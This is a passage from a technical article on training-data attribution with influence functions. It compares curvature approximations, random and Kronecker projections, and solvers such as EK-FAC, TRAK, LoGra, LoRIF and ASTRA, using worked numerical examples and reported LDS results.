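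Averaging the training loss over tokens instead of summing it divides every gradient by the sequence length T and therefore divides F by T². If λ is fixed, it becomes T² times larger relative to F, or about 260,000 times for 512 tokens, and the ranking approaches that of the dot product. If λ is proportional to the mean eigenvalue and all sequences have the same length, the error is easy to miss because the ranking is still correct, but the scores are T times too large if the measurement is summed over tokens. When lengths vary, each token in a 100-token text counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token text, so short texts dominate the top of the ranking. Averaging the measurement over tokens doesn't change the ranking for a single query, since it rescales all the scores equally. Luo and colleagues average over tokens in their queries but sum over tokens in the training loss.

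Fitting the matrices with the dataset's labels produces the empirical Fisher, which gives too much weight to texts the model predicts badly. A simple check is to fit S twice on the same texts with different random seeds. The two versions differ slightly if the labels are sampled. If they are identical and the seed controls the sampling, the code is probably using the dataset's labels.

The matrices are unreliable if the sample is too small. For a layer with 16,384 outputs, S cannot have full rank with fewer than 16,384 tokens, or 32 sequences of 512. Estimating the eigenvalues accurately takes many more sequences, because each sequence contributes only one squared value per direction. If the gradients were Gaussian, an eigenvalue estimate would typically be off by about 14% with 100 sequences and 1.4% with 10,000. Occasional very large gradients increase this error. A direction missing from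 the sample gets an eigenvalue near zero and a multiplier near 1/λ, which can inflate the scores of unusual texts, such as those in a rare language.

The sample can also be too narrow. Bao and colleagues fitted the pretraining matrices for their BLOOMZ test on English Wikipedia alone, although the model's pretraining data covered many languages. To detect either problem, one can refit the matrices on a separate sample of the full training mixture and compare the rankings. Agreement is reassuring only if the rankings also differ from the dot product's, since heavy damping alone can make the rankings agree.

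## Low-rank and random-projection approximations

EK-FAC recomputes the training gradients for every new batch of queries because full gradients are too large to store. Low-rank and random-projection methods shrink each gradient to m numbers, where m is far smaller than the number of parameters, and invert an m × m curvature matrix. The shrunken gradients fit on disk and can be reused, so later queries take seconds or minutes instead of hours. The quality of the scores depends on which m numbers a method keeps and how much damping it uses.

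### Working in m dimensions

Let P be a matrix with m rows and one column per parameter. It turns the gradients q and g into the shorter vectors Pq and Pg, and the curvature matrix F into PFPᵀ. The projected score is

(Pq)ᵀ(PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Pg).

With m = 4,096, the matrix has 17 million entries, and inverting it takes about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations, a fraction of a second on a GPU. Each projected gradient takes up 16 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so a million take up 16 gigabytes. Averaging the outer products of the projected gradients gives PFPᵀ directly, without forming F.

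The choice of space can change the ranking. The earlier loss ½(100a² + b²) gives an example when q = (1, 1), the training gradients are A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 1), and λ = 0.1.

| What one keeps | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 0.030 | 0.91 |
| Direction a only | 0.030 | 0 |
| Full gradients, but only the curvature along a | 0.030 | 10 |
| One random mixture, P = (1, 1) | 0.059 | 0.020 |

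Dropping b removes B's influence. Keeping the full gradients but treating b as flat inflates B's influence, because B then gets the largest possible multiplier, 1/λ = 10. The random mixture reduces each gradient to the sum of its entries, so q, A and B become 2, 3 and 1, and the curvature becomes 101. A then scores three times as high as B, as it does with the plain dot product.

### The Woodbury identity

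The third row of the table is an example of a low-rank matrix plus λI, which the Woodbury identity inverts. Suppose F has only r non-zero eigenvalues d₁, …, d_r, with eigenvectors v₁, …, v_r. The score is then

qᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g = (1/λ)[qᵀg − Σₖ dₖ/(dₖ + λ) · (vₖᵀq)(vₖᵀg)].

This is the gradient dot product minus a correction for each direction with known curvature. The fraction dₖ/(dₖ + λ) is close to 1 in steep directions, where the correction removes nearly all of the direction's contribution, and close to 0 in flat ones. For A, the formula gives 10 × (3 − 3 × 100/100.1) = 0.030. B has no correction, so its score is 10.

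The identity also works without eigenvectors. If F is the average outer product of n gradients, let U be the matrix whose columns are those gradients divided by √n, so that F = UUᵀ. Then

(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − U(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹Uᵀ].

The matrix to invert on the right is only n × n, and its entries come from dot products between the gradients. With 32 gradients, it is 32 × 32 regardless of the model's size. The identity is exact, so any error comes from using a low-rank F.

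### Arnoldi iteration

Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) chose the eigenvectors of the Hessian with the largest eigenvalues as the rows of P in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*. They found these eigenvectors by starting from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplying by H. Each multiplication enlarges the components in steep directions relative to the others. In the bowl, (1, 1) becomes (100, 1) and then (10,000, 1). Arnoldi iteration makes the successive vectors orthogonal and records how H acts on them in a small matrix, whose largest eigenvalues approximate those of H.

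If eₖ are the eigenvectors found and σₖ their eigenvalues, the score is Σₖ (eₖᵀq)(eₖᵀg)/σₖ. Each eₖᵀg is the rate at which the example's loss changes along eₖ, so one can compute it without forming the gradient. This method also computes the Hessian products only once, whereas LiSSA repeats them for every query. For a vision model with 300 million parameters, 200 products took 15 hours on a small TPU.

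Arnoldi iteration seems to keep the wrong directions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that the largest eigenvalues of H correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of its inverse, so the directions it keeps contribute least to the score. In the table above, it would keep direction a and lose B's influence entirely.

Schioppa and colleagues give two reasons for the choice. First, the parameter change in the influence formula minimises a quadratic function, and an error of size ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ raises that function by only ½ε²σ. In the bowl, an error of 0.1 raises the function by 0.5 along a and by 0.005 along b. However, with q = (1, 1), either error changes the measurement by 0.1, so this argument does not show that the score is accurate. The second reason, which is more convincing, is that noise in the estimate of H causes an error in the inverse whose variance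 grows as 1/σ², so the flat directions may be too noisy to use. They also tried finding the largest eigenvalues of the inverse directly, but got worse results.

Their experiments had mixed results. On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, they looked for mislabelled images by ranking each image by its influence on its own loss. The average precision was 92.9% with 100 Arnoldi directions, 93.9% with 100 random directions and no curvature, and 98.7% with TracIn on ten checkpoints. Curvature did help in machine translation, where the precision for finding scrambled sentence pairs was 47.8% with ten Arnoldi directions and 31.3% with ten random ones. None of these tests measured whether the scores predict the effect of retraining. Park and colleagues tested this with the LDS in 2023 and found that influence estimators of this generation did far worse than their own method, TRAK.

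### TRAK

TRAK projects gradients with a random matrix, so it needs no Hessian products. Park and colleagues first treat the model's output as linear in the parameters near their trained values. If the output is the log-odds of the correct label, the linearized model is a logistic regression with the gradient of the output as its input. Statisticians already had an accurate formula for the effect of removing an example from a logistic regression.

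Let φᵢ be the randomly projected output gradient for training example i, φ_q the one for the query, and pᵢ the probability that the model gives the correct label. If Φ is the matrix with the φᵢ as its rows, the TRAK score is

φ_qᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The product φᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the projected gradient of the loss with its sign reversed, so this is an undamped influence score with ΦᵀΦ as the curvature matrix. The original formula also divides by one minus the example's leverage and weights each example in the curvature matrix by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). According to *Small-to-Large Generalization (2025)*, Park and colleagues dropped both because the scores were no less predictive without them. Omitting the weights changes the matrix substantially. With them, an example with pᵢ = 0.99 would have about 1/25 the weight of one with pᵢ = 0.5, but TRAK weights the two equally.

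TRAK averages its scores over several trained models. On an image task and a language task, Park and colleagues found that it could match datamodels, which require thousands of retrained models, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. As m increased, the LDS rose and then fell. A plausible reason is that TRAK has no damping, so a larger space includes more directions that are nearly flat, where the inverse mostly amplifies noise.

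Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analyse each of TRAK's approximations in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. The leverage formula adds little error, but treating the model as linear can cause errors as large as the influence itself. Projection also distorts the scores. They estimate that keeping a hundredth of the dimensions shrinks an example's influence on an identical query about 100-fold and on an unrelated query about tenfold. The ratio between the two influences therefore falls about tenfold, but the difference remains visible if the ratio was large to begin with. They conclude that TRAK separates strong influences from weak ones but does not preserve the exact ranking. Their main proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples, which is rarely true of neural networks.

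### Projecting each layer from two sides

For language models, the random matrix itself becomes a problem. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, projecting the 67 million weights to 4,096 numbers requires a matrix with 2.7 × 10¹¹ entries, which take up about a terabyte. LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by projecting the layer's inputs and output-side gradients separately. If P_A and P_S are the two random matrices, the projected gradient of a sequence is

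Σₜ (P_S sₜ)(P_A aₜ)ᵀ.

Reducing each vector to 64 numbers again gives a projected gradient with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, but the two random matrices together have only 1.3 million entries. The combined projection is the Kronecker product P_A ⊗ P_S. Liu and colleagues note that this approach keeps the gradient in factored form, so a score can still be split by token. TRAK's projection of the flattened gradient is still useful for layers whose gradients have no such form.

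TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in the same year, also projects from two sides. It normalises the gradients to improve the tracing of facts. Its curvature matrix is the average outer product of the compressed gradients. Since the training gradients use the dataset's labels, this matrix is a compressed empirical Fisher. LoGra's matrix is also one, although papers often describe it as a Gauss-Newton approximation.

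### LoRIF

LoGra's scores improve as the projected dimension grows, but storage and the size of the curvature matrix grow too. *LoRIF* reports that LoGra needed 575 GiB to store the gradients of GPT-2 small for 232,585 training sequences. Answering 1,000 queries took 211 seconds, 96% of which was spent loading those gradients.

LoRIF, from January 2026, adds two approximations. It first replaces each projected gradient matrix with a low-rank one, often a single outer product uvᵀ. For a GPT-2 layer with a 96 × 384 projected gradient, the outer product requires storing 96 + 384 = 480 numbers instead of 36,864. LoRIF then keeps only the r directions of largest curvature and applies the Woodbury identity. For a 192 × 768 projected gradient, the full curvature matrix would take 87 GB, while 4,096 directions take 2.4 GB. Together, these approximations cut the time for 1,000 queries from 211 to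 7 seconds at the same projected dimension.

The first step is more harmful than the second. In GPT-2 small, a single outer product captures only 30% to 38% of the sum of squared entries in a typical projected gradient. With 192 × 768 projections and 4,096 curvature directions, this compression lowered the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207, but reduced storage from 2,298 to 17 GiB. The saved storage makes room for larger projections, and with 511 GiB, LoRIF reached an LDS of 0.343, compared with 0.312 for LoGra with 575 GiB. Part of that difference may come from the damping, since the two methods set λ differently.

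*LoRIF* also reports a run on Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Computing and storing the index took about 200 hours on two H200 GPUs, and scoring 1,000 queries then took 14 minutes. Retraining was infeasible, so the paper tested the rankings by taking one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measuring how much the probability of the query's text rose. It rose by 0.39% with LoRIF's examples and 0.18% with LoGra's. This test shows that the top examples are useful for a further training step, but not that the method can predict how the model would behave if it had been trained without them.

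Other work speeds up the projection itself. GraSS, from 2025, discards some entries before projecting. With 17 GiB of storage on GPT-2 small, its version for linear layers had an LDS of about 0.10, half that of LoRIF. Adding a learned mask of this kind to LoRIF sped up the construction of the compressed gradients by 39% with almost no loss in LDS at that storage level.

### How many dimensions a random projection needs

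The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that projecting n vectors to m dimensions approximately preserves the distances between them if m is large enough relative to log n. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that preserving distances does not guarantee preserving the inverse.

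For example, suppose F is the identity matrix in 10,000 dimensions and we project to 1,000. The length of a typical vector changes by only about 2%. But the total curvature is still about 10,000, spread over a tenth as many directions, so the projected matrix has a curvature of about 10 in each. Without damping, the influence of a unit gradient on itself should be 1, but the projected score is about 0.1. If this factor were the same for all gradients, the ranking would not change, but in general it depends on the gradient's direction.

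Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, the projection preserves every score between gradients in the range of F (the directions in which F has curvature) only if it maps none of those directions to zero, which requires m to be at least the rank of F. If m is smaller, some gradient with a positive influence on itself has a projected score of zero. In a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is typically close to the number of examples, so m would have to grow with the dataset.

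Damping relaxes this requirement. What matters then is the effective dimension,

d_λ = Σₖ σₖ/(σₖ + λ),

which adds up the same fractions that appear in the Woodbury identity. Directions with curvature well above λ count as almost 1, and those well below it hardly count. With λ = 1:

| Eigenvalue | Contribution to the effective dimension |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 |
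| 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Total | 2.5 |

The rank is 5, but the effective dimension is 2.5. It falls to 1.5 with λ = 10 and rises to 4.4 with λ = 0.01. In the example with 10,000 dimensions, λ = 100 gives an effective dimension of 99. The exact score is then 1/101, and the projected score is about 1/110, only 8% lower, because the damping is larger than the distorted curvature.

In general, a projection with m on the order of d_λ/ε² keeps the error below

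ε√(qᵀF⁻¹q · gᵀF⁻¹g)

with high probability, where F⁻¹ is the pseudo-inverse if F is not invertible. Hu and colleagues also construct matrices for which a Gaussian random projection with fewer dimensions fails, so the requirement cannot be relaxed for all matrices.

The guarantee is weak for gradients in flat directions because the bound contains undamped scores. A unit gradient along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 has an undamped self-influence of 100 but a damped self-influence of 0.99. Even with ε = 0.01, the bound allows an error as large as the damped score. This limitation is important because Wang and colleagues found that low-curvature directions matter for predicting retraining.

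### Kronecker projections and queries outside the range

Two-sided projections such as LoGra's use less memory than ordinary random projections but need more dimensions. Hu and colleagues analyse them for curvature of the K-FAC form A ⊗ S. Without damping, P_A needs at least as many rows as the rank of A, and P_S at least as many as the rank of S. With damping, the number of rows in each must grow as 1/ε², where ε is the error, so their product, the total dimension m, grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many dimensions, compared with four times for an ordinary random projection. The proof does not cover EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues, and a real layer's curvature is not exactly a Kronecker product.

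Random projection can also distort scores through the query gradient. If F is the empirical Fisher, every training gradient used to compute it lies in its range, but a query gradient usually also has a component orthogonal to that range. This component contributes nothing to the exact score, because multiplying by (F + λI)⁻¹ keeps it orthogonal to every training gradient. A random projection mixes it with the component inside the range, so it can change the score. For example, let F = diag(1, 0) and λ = 0.1, with training gradient g = (1, 0) and query gradient q = (0, 1). The exact score is 0, but projecting with P = (1, 1) turns both gradients into 1 and gives a score of 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91.

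Hu and colleagues call this error "leakage". Their bound on it shrinks as m grows, but again requires m to be on the order of the rank rather than the effective dimension. The bound also contains a term proportional to 1/λ², so it is very loose when λ is small.

In the paper's experiments, leakage was less of a problem than the bound suggests. The experiments used logistic regression and a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, and a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR-10 images, each with 5,000 training examples. The effective dimension was often far below the rank, and the 95th percentile of the error started to fall once m reached roughly the effective dimension.

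A small projection error did not guarantee a high LDS. Heavy damping brought the projected scores very close to the unprojected ones but also removed useful curvature, and the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate λ. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend first choosing the λ that maximises the LDS on validation queries with a large m. One can then set m to a multiple of the effective dimension at that λ. Multiples between 10 and 100 were enough in their tests. The theory covers only agreement with the unprojected score, so a separate test has to check whether that score predicts retraining.

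### When the inverse is close to the identity

A low-rank matrix can also fail because it contains too little curvature. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues found that an empirical Fisher from 32 examples gave scores close to plain dot products. By the Woodbury identity, the damped inverse is exactly 1/λ times the identity outside the span of the 32 gradients, so the correction subtracted from the dot product involves only that span, in a space of about 6 × 10⁸ dimensions.

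The query gradients before and after preconditioning had a cosine similarity of 0.987. If the correction removed everything inside the span, the span would have contained only 2.6% of the original gradient's squared length. More examples would have helped slowly, because the gradients were nearly orthogonal to each other, with an average cosine of −0.002. Doubling the number of examples increased the share of the gradient that they captured by a factor of only about 1.3. At that rate, ten doublings, to about 33,000 examples, would increase that share about 14-fold.

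The near-orthogonality also made the 32 × 32 matrix easy to invert, so the solver's small residual did not reveal the problem. Comparing the query gradient before and after preconditioning is a better check and takes almost no computation.

DataInf, a method that Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2023, can have a similar problem. The exact calculation averages the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI over the training examples and then inverts the result. DataInf swaps the order, inverting each example's matrix and then averaging the inverses. Each inverse follows from the Woodbury identity with a single gradient:

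(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)].

This is very fast, but averaging the inverses can give a very different result from inverting the average. Suppose again that each training example has curvature 100 along one of 100 directions and none along the others. The average curvature is 1 in every direction, so with λ = 0.1 the multiplier should be 1/1.1 = 0.91. In any given direction, however, 99% of the individual inverses have a multiplier of 10, so their average is 9.9.

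More generally, each example's correction lowers the multipliers below 1/λ by fractions that sum to less than 1 over all directions, so the fractions for the average also sum to less than 1. With the correct order, they sum to the effective dimension, which is 91 in this example. DataInf can therefore correct for little more than one steep direction in each block of parameters. *LoRIF* notes that DataInf's experiments focused on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a pair of small matrices per layer. Such a block has far fewer directions, which should limit the error.

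### Comparison with EK-FAC

*LoRIF* compares these methods on GPT-2 small, with 232,585 training sequences and 487 queries. Storage refers to the curvature matrices for EK-FAC and to the projected training gradients for the other methods.

| Method | Storage | Time for 487 queries | LDS | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 | Curvature between layers and between its eigenvectors |
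| LoGra | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 | Curvature between layers; gradients outside the projected space |
| LoRIF, large | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 | As LoGra, plus the smaller parts of each projected gradient and the flatter curvature directions |
| LoRIF, small | 17 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 | As above, but more of each gradient and more directions |
| Projected dot product | 575 GiB | 210 s | 0.058 | All curvature; gradients outside the projected space |

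LoGra and the dot product used projections of the same size, so the rise from 0.058 to 0.312 comes from the inverse. This is good evidence that even a compressed empirical Fisher contains useful curvature if it is estimated from enough examples.

EK-FAC had the highest LDS and needed the least storage, but it took far longer per batch of queries. Setup took 7 hours for EK-FAC, 6 hours for the large version of LoRIF and 37 minutes for LoGra. For 100 batches of this size, EK-FAC would take about 2,000 hours in total and the large version of LoRIF about 14.

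Projection can give almost the same LDS as EK-FAC. When the experimenters skipped the low-rank compression of the gradients and kept 16,384 curvature directions, the LDS was 0.388. This took 2,298 GiB of storage and 26 minutes for the 487 queries.

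## Which approximation errors damage the scores and how to reduce them

In small models, influence scores have generally predicted the results of retraining better when computed with more accurate curvature matrices. The score is only a first-order estimate, usually computed on a network that has not converged, so the formula's own errors could have outweighed those in the matrix. The most harmful approximation differs between networks, and it is often not the one that changes the matrix most.

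### Comparing five matrices

Hong and colleagues computed scores with five matrices, each a simplification of the one before: the Hessian H, the Gauss-Newton matrix G, G without the entries between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. To be able to compute the exact Hessian, they used networks with fewer than 10,000 weights and a dataset of 1,797 handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They chose tanh units because H and G would have been identical within each layer with ReLU units. They varied the training length and the number and width of layers. For each setting, they trained about 5,000 networks on random halves of the training data to measure the LDS.

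They also needed a measure of how accurate each matrix was. Comparing its inverse with H⁻¹ was not an option, since H was singular or nearly so. Instead, they applied the approximate inverse Ĥ⁻¹ to a training gradient v, multiplied the result by H, and checked whether this gave v back. The error is

‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖²,

averaged over the training gradients. For example, if H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, Ĥ has 100 and 2, and v = (1, 1), then HĤ⁻¹v is (1, 0.5) and the error is 0.25/2 = 0.125.

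This residual test needs only Hessian-vector products, so it is also feasible on larger models. But scores can be good when the error is large and bad when it is small. If Ĥ is half of H, the error is 1, even though the ranking of the training examples is exactly right. Underestimating the curvature along a direction tenfold gives an error of 81 for a gradient in that direction, while overestimating it tenfold gives only 0.81. As with the residual that solvers use as a stopping rule, mistakes in flat directions barely increase the error if the gradient has only a small component there.

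### Where the error and the LDS loss come from

Across the settings, lower error generally went with a higher LDS. The Hessian scored at least as high as G, followed by the exact single-layer blocks, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows how much each of the four simplifications contributes to the total gap between the Hessian and K-FAC for a network with eight layers of 16 units.

| Simplification | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
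|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace H with G | 3.5% | 72% | 2.6% | 19% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Drop the entries between layers | 7% | 13% | 13% | 26% | 8% | 47% |
| Replace the exact blocks with EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 27% | 30% | 51% | 9% |
| Drop the eigenvalue correction | 60% | 18% | 58% | 24% | 41% | 39% |

Each column adds up to about 100%, so the table does not show how large the gap was. The gap narrowed as training went on, and a better matrix helped less near convergence.

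Hong and colleagues name the mismatch in K-FAC's eigenvalues as the main source of error. In their table, this holds at 10 and 100 epochs, but at 1,000 epochs replacing exact blocks with EK-FAC accounts for a larger share of the error, 51%. EK-FAC has the best possible eigenvalues for its eigenvectors, so this error comes from eigenvectors that point in the wrong directions.

The LDS loss is distributed differently from the error. At 10 epochs, replacing H with G accounts for 3.5% of the error but 72% of the LDS loss. At 1,000 epochs, dropping the entries between layers accounts for 8% of the error and 47% of the loss. This may be partly because the residual test is insensitive to flat directions. Reducing only the largest error in the matrix may improve the LDS little.

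H predicted retraining best at 10 epochs, which is surprising because the Hessian of a barely trained network can have negative eigenvalues, and these can reverse the predicted change in the parameters. The experimenters' pseudo-inverse keeps negative eigenvalues whose size exceeds the cut-off. They could compute every eigenvalue exactly, but an iterative solver on a large model would diverge or stop early because of negative curvature, so H remains impractical there.

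In deeper networks, the LDS was lower for every matrix. Entries between layers made up a larger part of G, and the eigenvectors that K-FAC and EK-FAC share overlapped less with the true ones. The larger entries between layers count against the common assumption that a classifier's curvature is nearly block-diagonal, although the theory behind that assumption concerns many more than ten classes. Width had a smaller effect on the LDS, but the share of the LDS loss due to each approximation varied erratically with width. In the shallowest networks, dropping the entries between layers accounted for 9%, 47%, 25% and 43% of the loss at widths of 16, 32, 64 and 128. The individual percentages are therefore probably noisy, and the overall ordering of the methods is better supported.

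### Whether the results carry over to language models

The study covers only one dataset and tiny fully connected networks. It used no damping and discarded eigenvalues below a single cut-off of 10⁻⁴. In practice people almost always add a damping term λ, so K-FAC's errors in eigenvalues well below λ have little effect.

This may explain a result in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), which compared K-FAC with EK-FAC on a GPT-2-type model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The comparison used a damping setting of 0.1, 16 pairs of query sentences and 500,000 candidate sentences for each of several grammatical features. The two methods ranked the candidates similarly, and EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve attribution, so the experimenters used K-FAC for their main tests. The rankings changed more when they switched between two ways of saving memory,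 randomly projecting the gradients and storing low-rank versions of the preconditioned query gradients.

Sindlinger and colleagues judged the methods by whether the top-ranked sentences had the relevant property, not by the LDS, so the similar rankings do not show that the correction is useless for predicting retraining. But they are a reason not to apply the percentages from the digit classifiers to a damped language model.

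### How ASTRA corrects EK-FAC

An iterative solver avoids EK-FAC's errors but converges very slowly in flat directions. ASTRA, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses EK-FAC's inverse to speed up the Neumann iterations. If G_EK is EK-FAC's approximation of G, the update is

s_new = s − α(G_EK + λ′I)⁻¹[(G_batch + λI)s − q].

The bracketed term is the same as in the ordinary iteration and measures how far the current s is from solving (G + λI)s = q, estimated on one batch of data. ASTRA multiplies that term by EK-FAC's damped inverse, which enlarges the correction in flat directions and shrinks it in steep ones.

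Starting from s = 0, the bracket is simply −q. With a step size α = 1 and matching damping, λ′ = λ, the first update therefore gives

s = (G_EK + λI)⁻¹q,

which is exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps improve on it. Apart from the noise of sampling batches, the iteration stops changing only when (G + λI)s = q, whatever the errors in G_EK. Those errors affect how fast the solver converges and not what it converges to.

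We can follow this in the earlier example of a layer for which EK-FAC ranks two training examples in the wrong order. The exact block was [[8, 2], [2, 2]], EK-FAC's approximation was [[8, 0], [0, 2]], and the query gradient was (6, 1). The table shows the scores after each step, with α = 1, no damping, and the exact block instead of a batch estimate.

| Step | s | Score of the example with gradient (2, 1) | Score of the example with gradient (2, −1) |
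|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as EK-FAC) | (0.75, 0.50) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.63, −0.25) | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | (0.81, −0.13) | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 4 | (0.78, −0.31) | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| Exact solution | (0.83, −0.33) | 1.33 | 2.00 |

The second step already puts the two examples in the right order, and the scores then approach their exact values.

Preconditioning speeds up convergence by making the curvature nearly equal in all directions. Suppose G and G_EK have the same eigenvectors, and EK-FAC's damped eigenvalues are all within a factor of two of the true ones. After preconditioning, every eigenvalue lies between 0.5 and 2. With α = 0.5, each step multiplies the remaining error by at most 0.75, so at most about 0.3% of the error remains in any direction after 20 steps. Without preconditioning or damping, if the eigenvalues range from 1,000 down to 0.001, reaching the same accuracy in the flattest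 direction takes almost six million steps.

In practice, ASTRA takes smaller steps and needs more of them. In speed tests on four datasets, its best step size was always 0.01, whereas the best size for the ordinary iteration varied a hundredfold. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, but it can still be slow in directions where EK-FAC greatly overestimates the curvature. If the overestimate is tenfold, 200 steps of size 0.01 remove only about 18% of the error in that direction.

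### How much ASTRA improves the LDS

Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with EK-FAC in seven settings: two regression datasets, four image tasks and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Both methods used the same damping, λ = 1/(ηK), computed from the learning rate η and number of steps K in different parts of training. ASTRA gave a higher LDS in almost every setting. With a single trained model, its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores over several models often raised it to 0.6.

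The largest gain was on the convolutional network ResNet-9, where the averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so EK-FAC also assumes that the derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated and that their statistics are the same everywhere. ASTRA's products with G don't require either assumption.

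On FashionMNIST, much of ASTRA's benefit appeared only after averaging over models. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training was the main obstacle there, which would limit how much a more accurate inverse for one network could help. One should therefore expect less from ASTRA on a single large model that is too expensive to retrain.

Using the same λ for both methods isolates the effect of the inverse, but that λ may not have been the best one for EK-FAC. If EK-FAC's errors are worst in flat directions, it might do better with heavier damping, and tuning λ separately for each method could narrow the gap.

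### Why low-curvature directions matter

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues tested which directions the improvement comes from. They trained networks on 6,144 images of digits or clothing and set λ to only 0.0001 so that flat directions would have a visible effect. They sorted EK-FAC's eigenvectors by eigenvalue and formed five nested subspaces, ranging from only the directions with curvature above 0.1 to all those above 0.00001. While the solver ran, they projected its current solution onto each subspace and computed the LDS from the projection.

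Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. With all five curvature levels included, the LDS kept rising after the solution in the high-curvature directions had stopped changing, because the lower-curvature directions were still converging. Plain Neumann iterations converged slowly in those directions, and ASTRA converged much faster. The evidence comes from two small networks, and the subspaces were built from EK-FAC's eigenvectors because computing the true ones would have taken too much compute. Still, the experiment measured the LDS directly, so it is more relevant to attribution than a comparison of matrices.

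Given this result, early stopping looks more harmful than one would expect from the residual, because the extra damping from stopping early mainly suppresses flat directions. Stopping the plain iterations on the digits after 1,000 steps would add damping of about 100 times the chosen λ.

### Why the best damping is not the smallest

Making λ too small can lower the LDS. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested many settings of common attribution methods on two image tasks and one text task, using 50 retrained models for each LDS. As λ increased, the LDS often rose to a peak and then fell, and the paper gives a theoretical argument for this shape. In one test with the conjugate gradient method, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

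The two findings are compatible if flat directions contain useful information that a crude inverse can't recover. Damping then helps because it suppresses more error than information. A more accurate inverse should need less damping, so a λ tuned for one method may be wrong for another.

The same trade-off affects methods that reduce the dimension of the gradients. Arnoldi iteration keeps the directions of largest curvature, much like the smallest subspace in the experiment. Random projection does not discard flat directions outright, but using a smaller λ to preserve them requires a larger projection dimension, according to the effective-dimension rule of Hu and colleagues.

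Increasing the projected dimension without adjusting λ can make the scores worse, as Park and colleagues saw with TRAK. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that TRAK did badly with 8,192 dimensions when λ was small, but that a larger dimension gave a higher LDS once they tuned λ. This supports the view that too little damping caused the fall in TRAK's LDS.

### Where to spend extra computation

Of these improvements, tuning λ takes the least computation. With EK-FAC, one adds the new λ to the stored eigenvalues, preconditions the query gradients again and repeats the dot products. A single pass over the training data can score several values of λ. Judging the results is harder because the LDS requires retraining. Wang, Deng and colleagues propose an indicator for choosing λ without retraining, and it worked for several types of influence score in their tests. They also found that the choice of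 checkpoint matters, since scores computed after five epochs of training had the highest LDS on their digit classifier but worked poorly for ResNet-9.

The eigenvalue correction is usually the next step, since it takes only one more pass over a sample of the data for each model. In the eight settings Hong and colleagues tested, leaving it out accounted for 18% to 46% of the drop in LDS when K-FAC replaces the Hessian. For a large language model, one can first compare the K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings on a subset of the data. If they hardly differ at the λ in use, the correction is unlikely to be worth another pass over a larger sample.

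ASTRA is most useful for a small number of important queries, especially on convolutional or deep networks, where EK-FAC's assumptions fail most. Each query needs its own solve. For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues ran each solve for 300 steps on batches of 16 sequences, which takes very roughly as much computation as 10,000 to 20,000 training gradients. This is little compared with searching ten million sequences for one query, but if 1,000 queries share the search, the solves take at least as much computation as the search. GPT-2 was also the largest model tested, and larger ones may need more steps.

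A trial on a few queries can show whether ASTRA is worth using more widely. If many more steps leave the EK-FAC ranking almost unchanged, errors in the inverse are probably not the main problem. This conclusion is reliable only if the flat directions have converged, so the trial should use several step counts and step sizes.

More solver steps cannot remove the error from replacing H with G, because ASTRA converges to the solution for G. In the digit networks trained for only 10 epochs, this replacement caused most of the drop in LDS. For models that stopped far from convergence, computation may be better used to follow an example's effect through training. SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, does this by dividing training into a few segments and approximating the effect within each. It still uses G, but it does not assume that training reached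 an optimum.

Using ASTRA to compute the inverses in SOURCE raised the LDS in most settings. With three segments, this takes up to three solves per query. SOURCE also has to estimate how much of an effect from one segment survives the later ones. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that calculating this more accurately improved the scores, so they kept EK-FAC for it and used the extra computation for the inverses.

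## Whether preconditioned scores identify the training data that mattered

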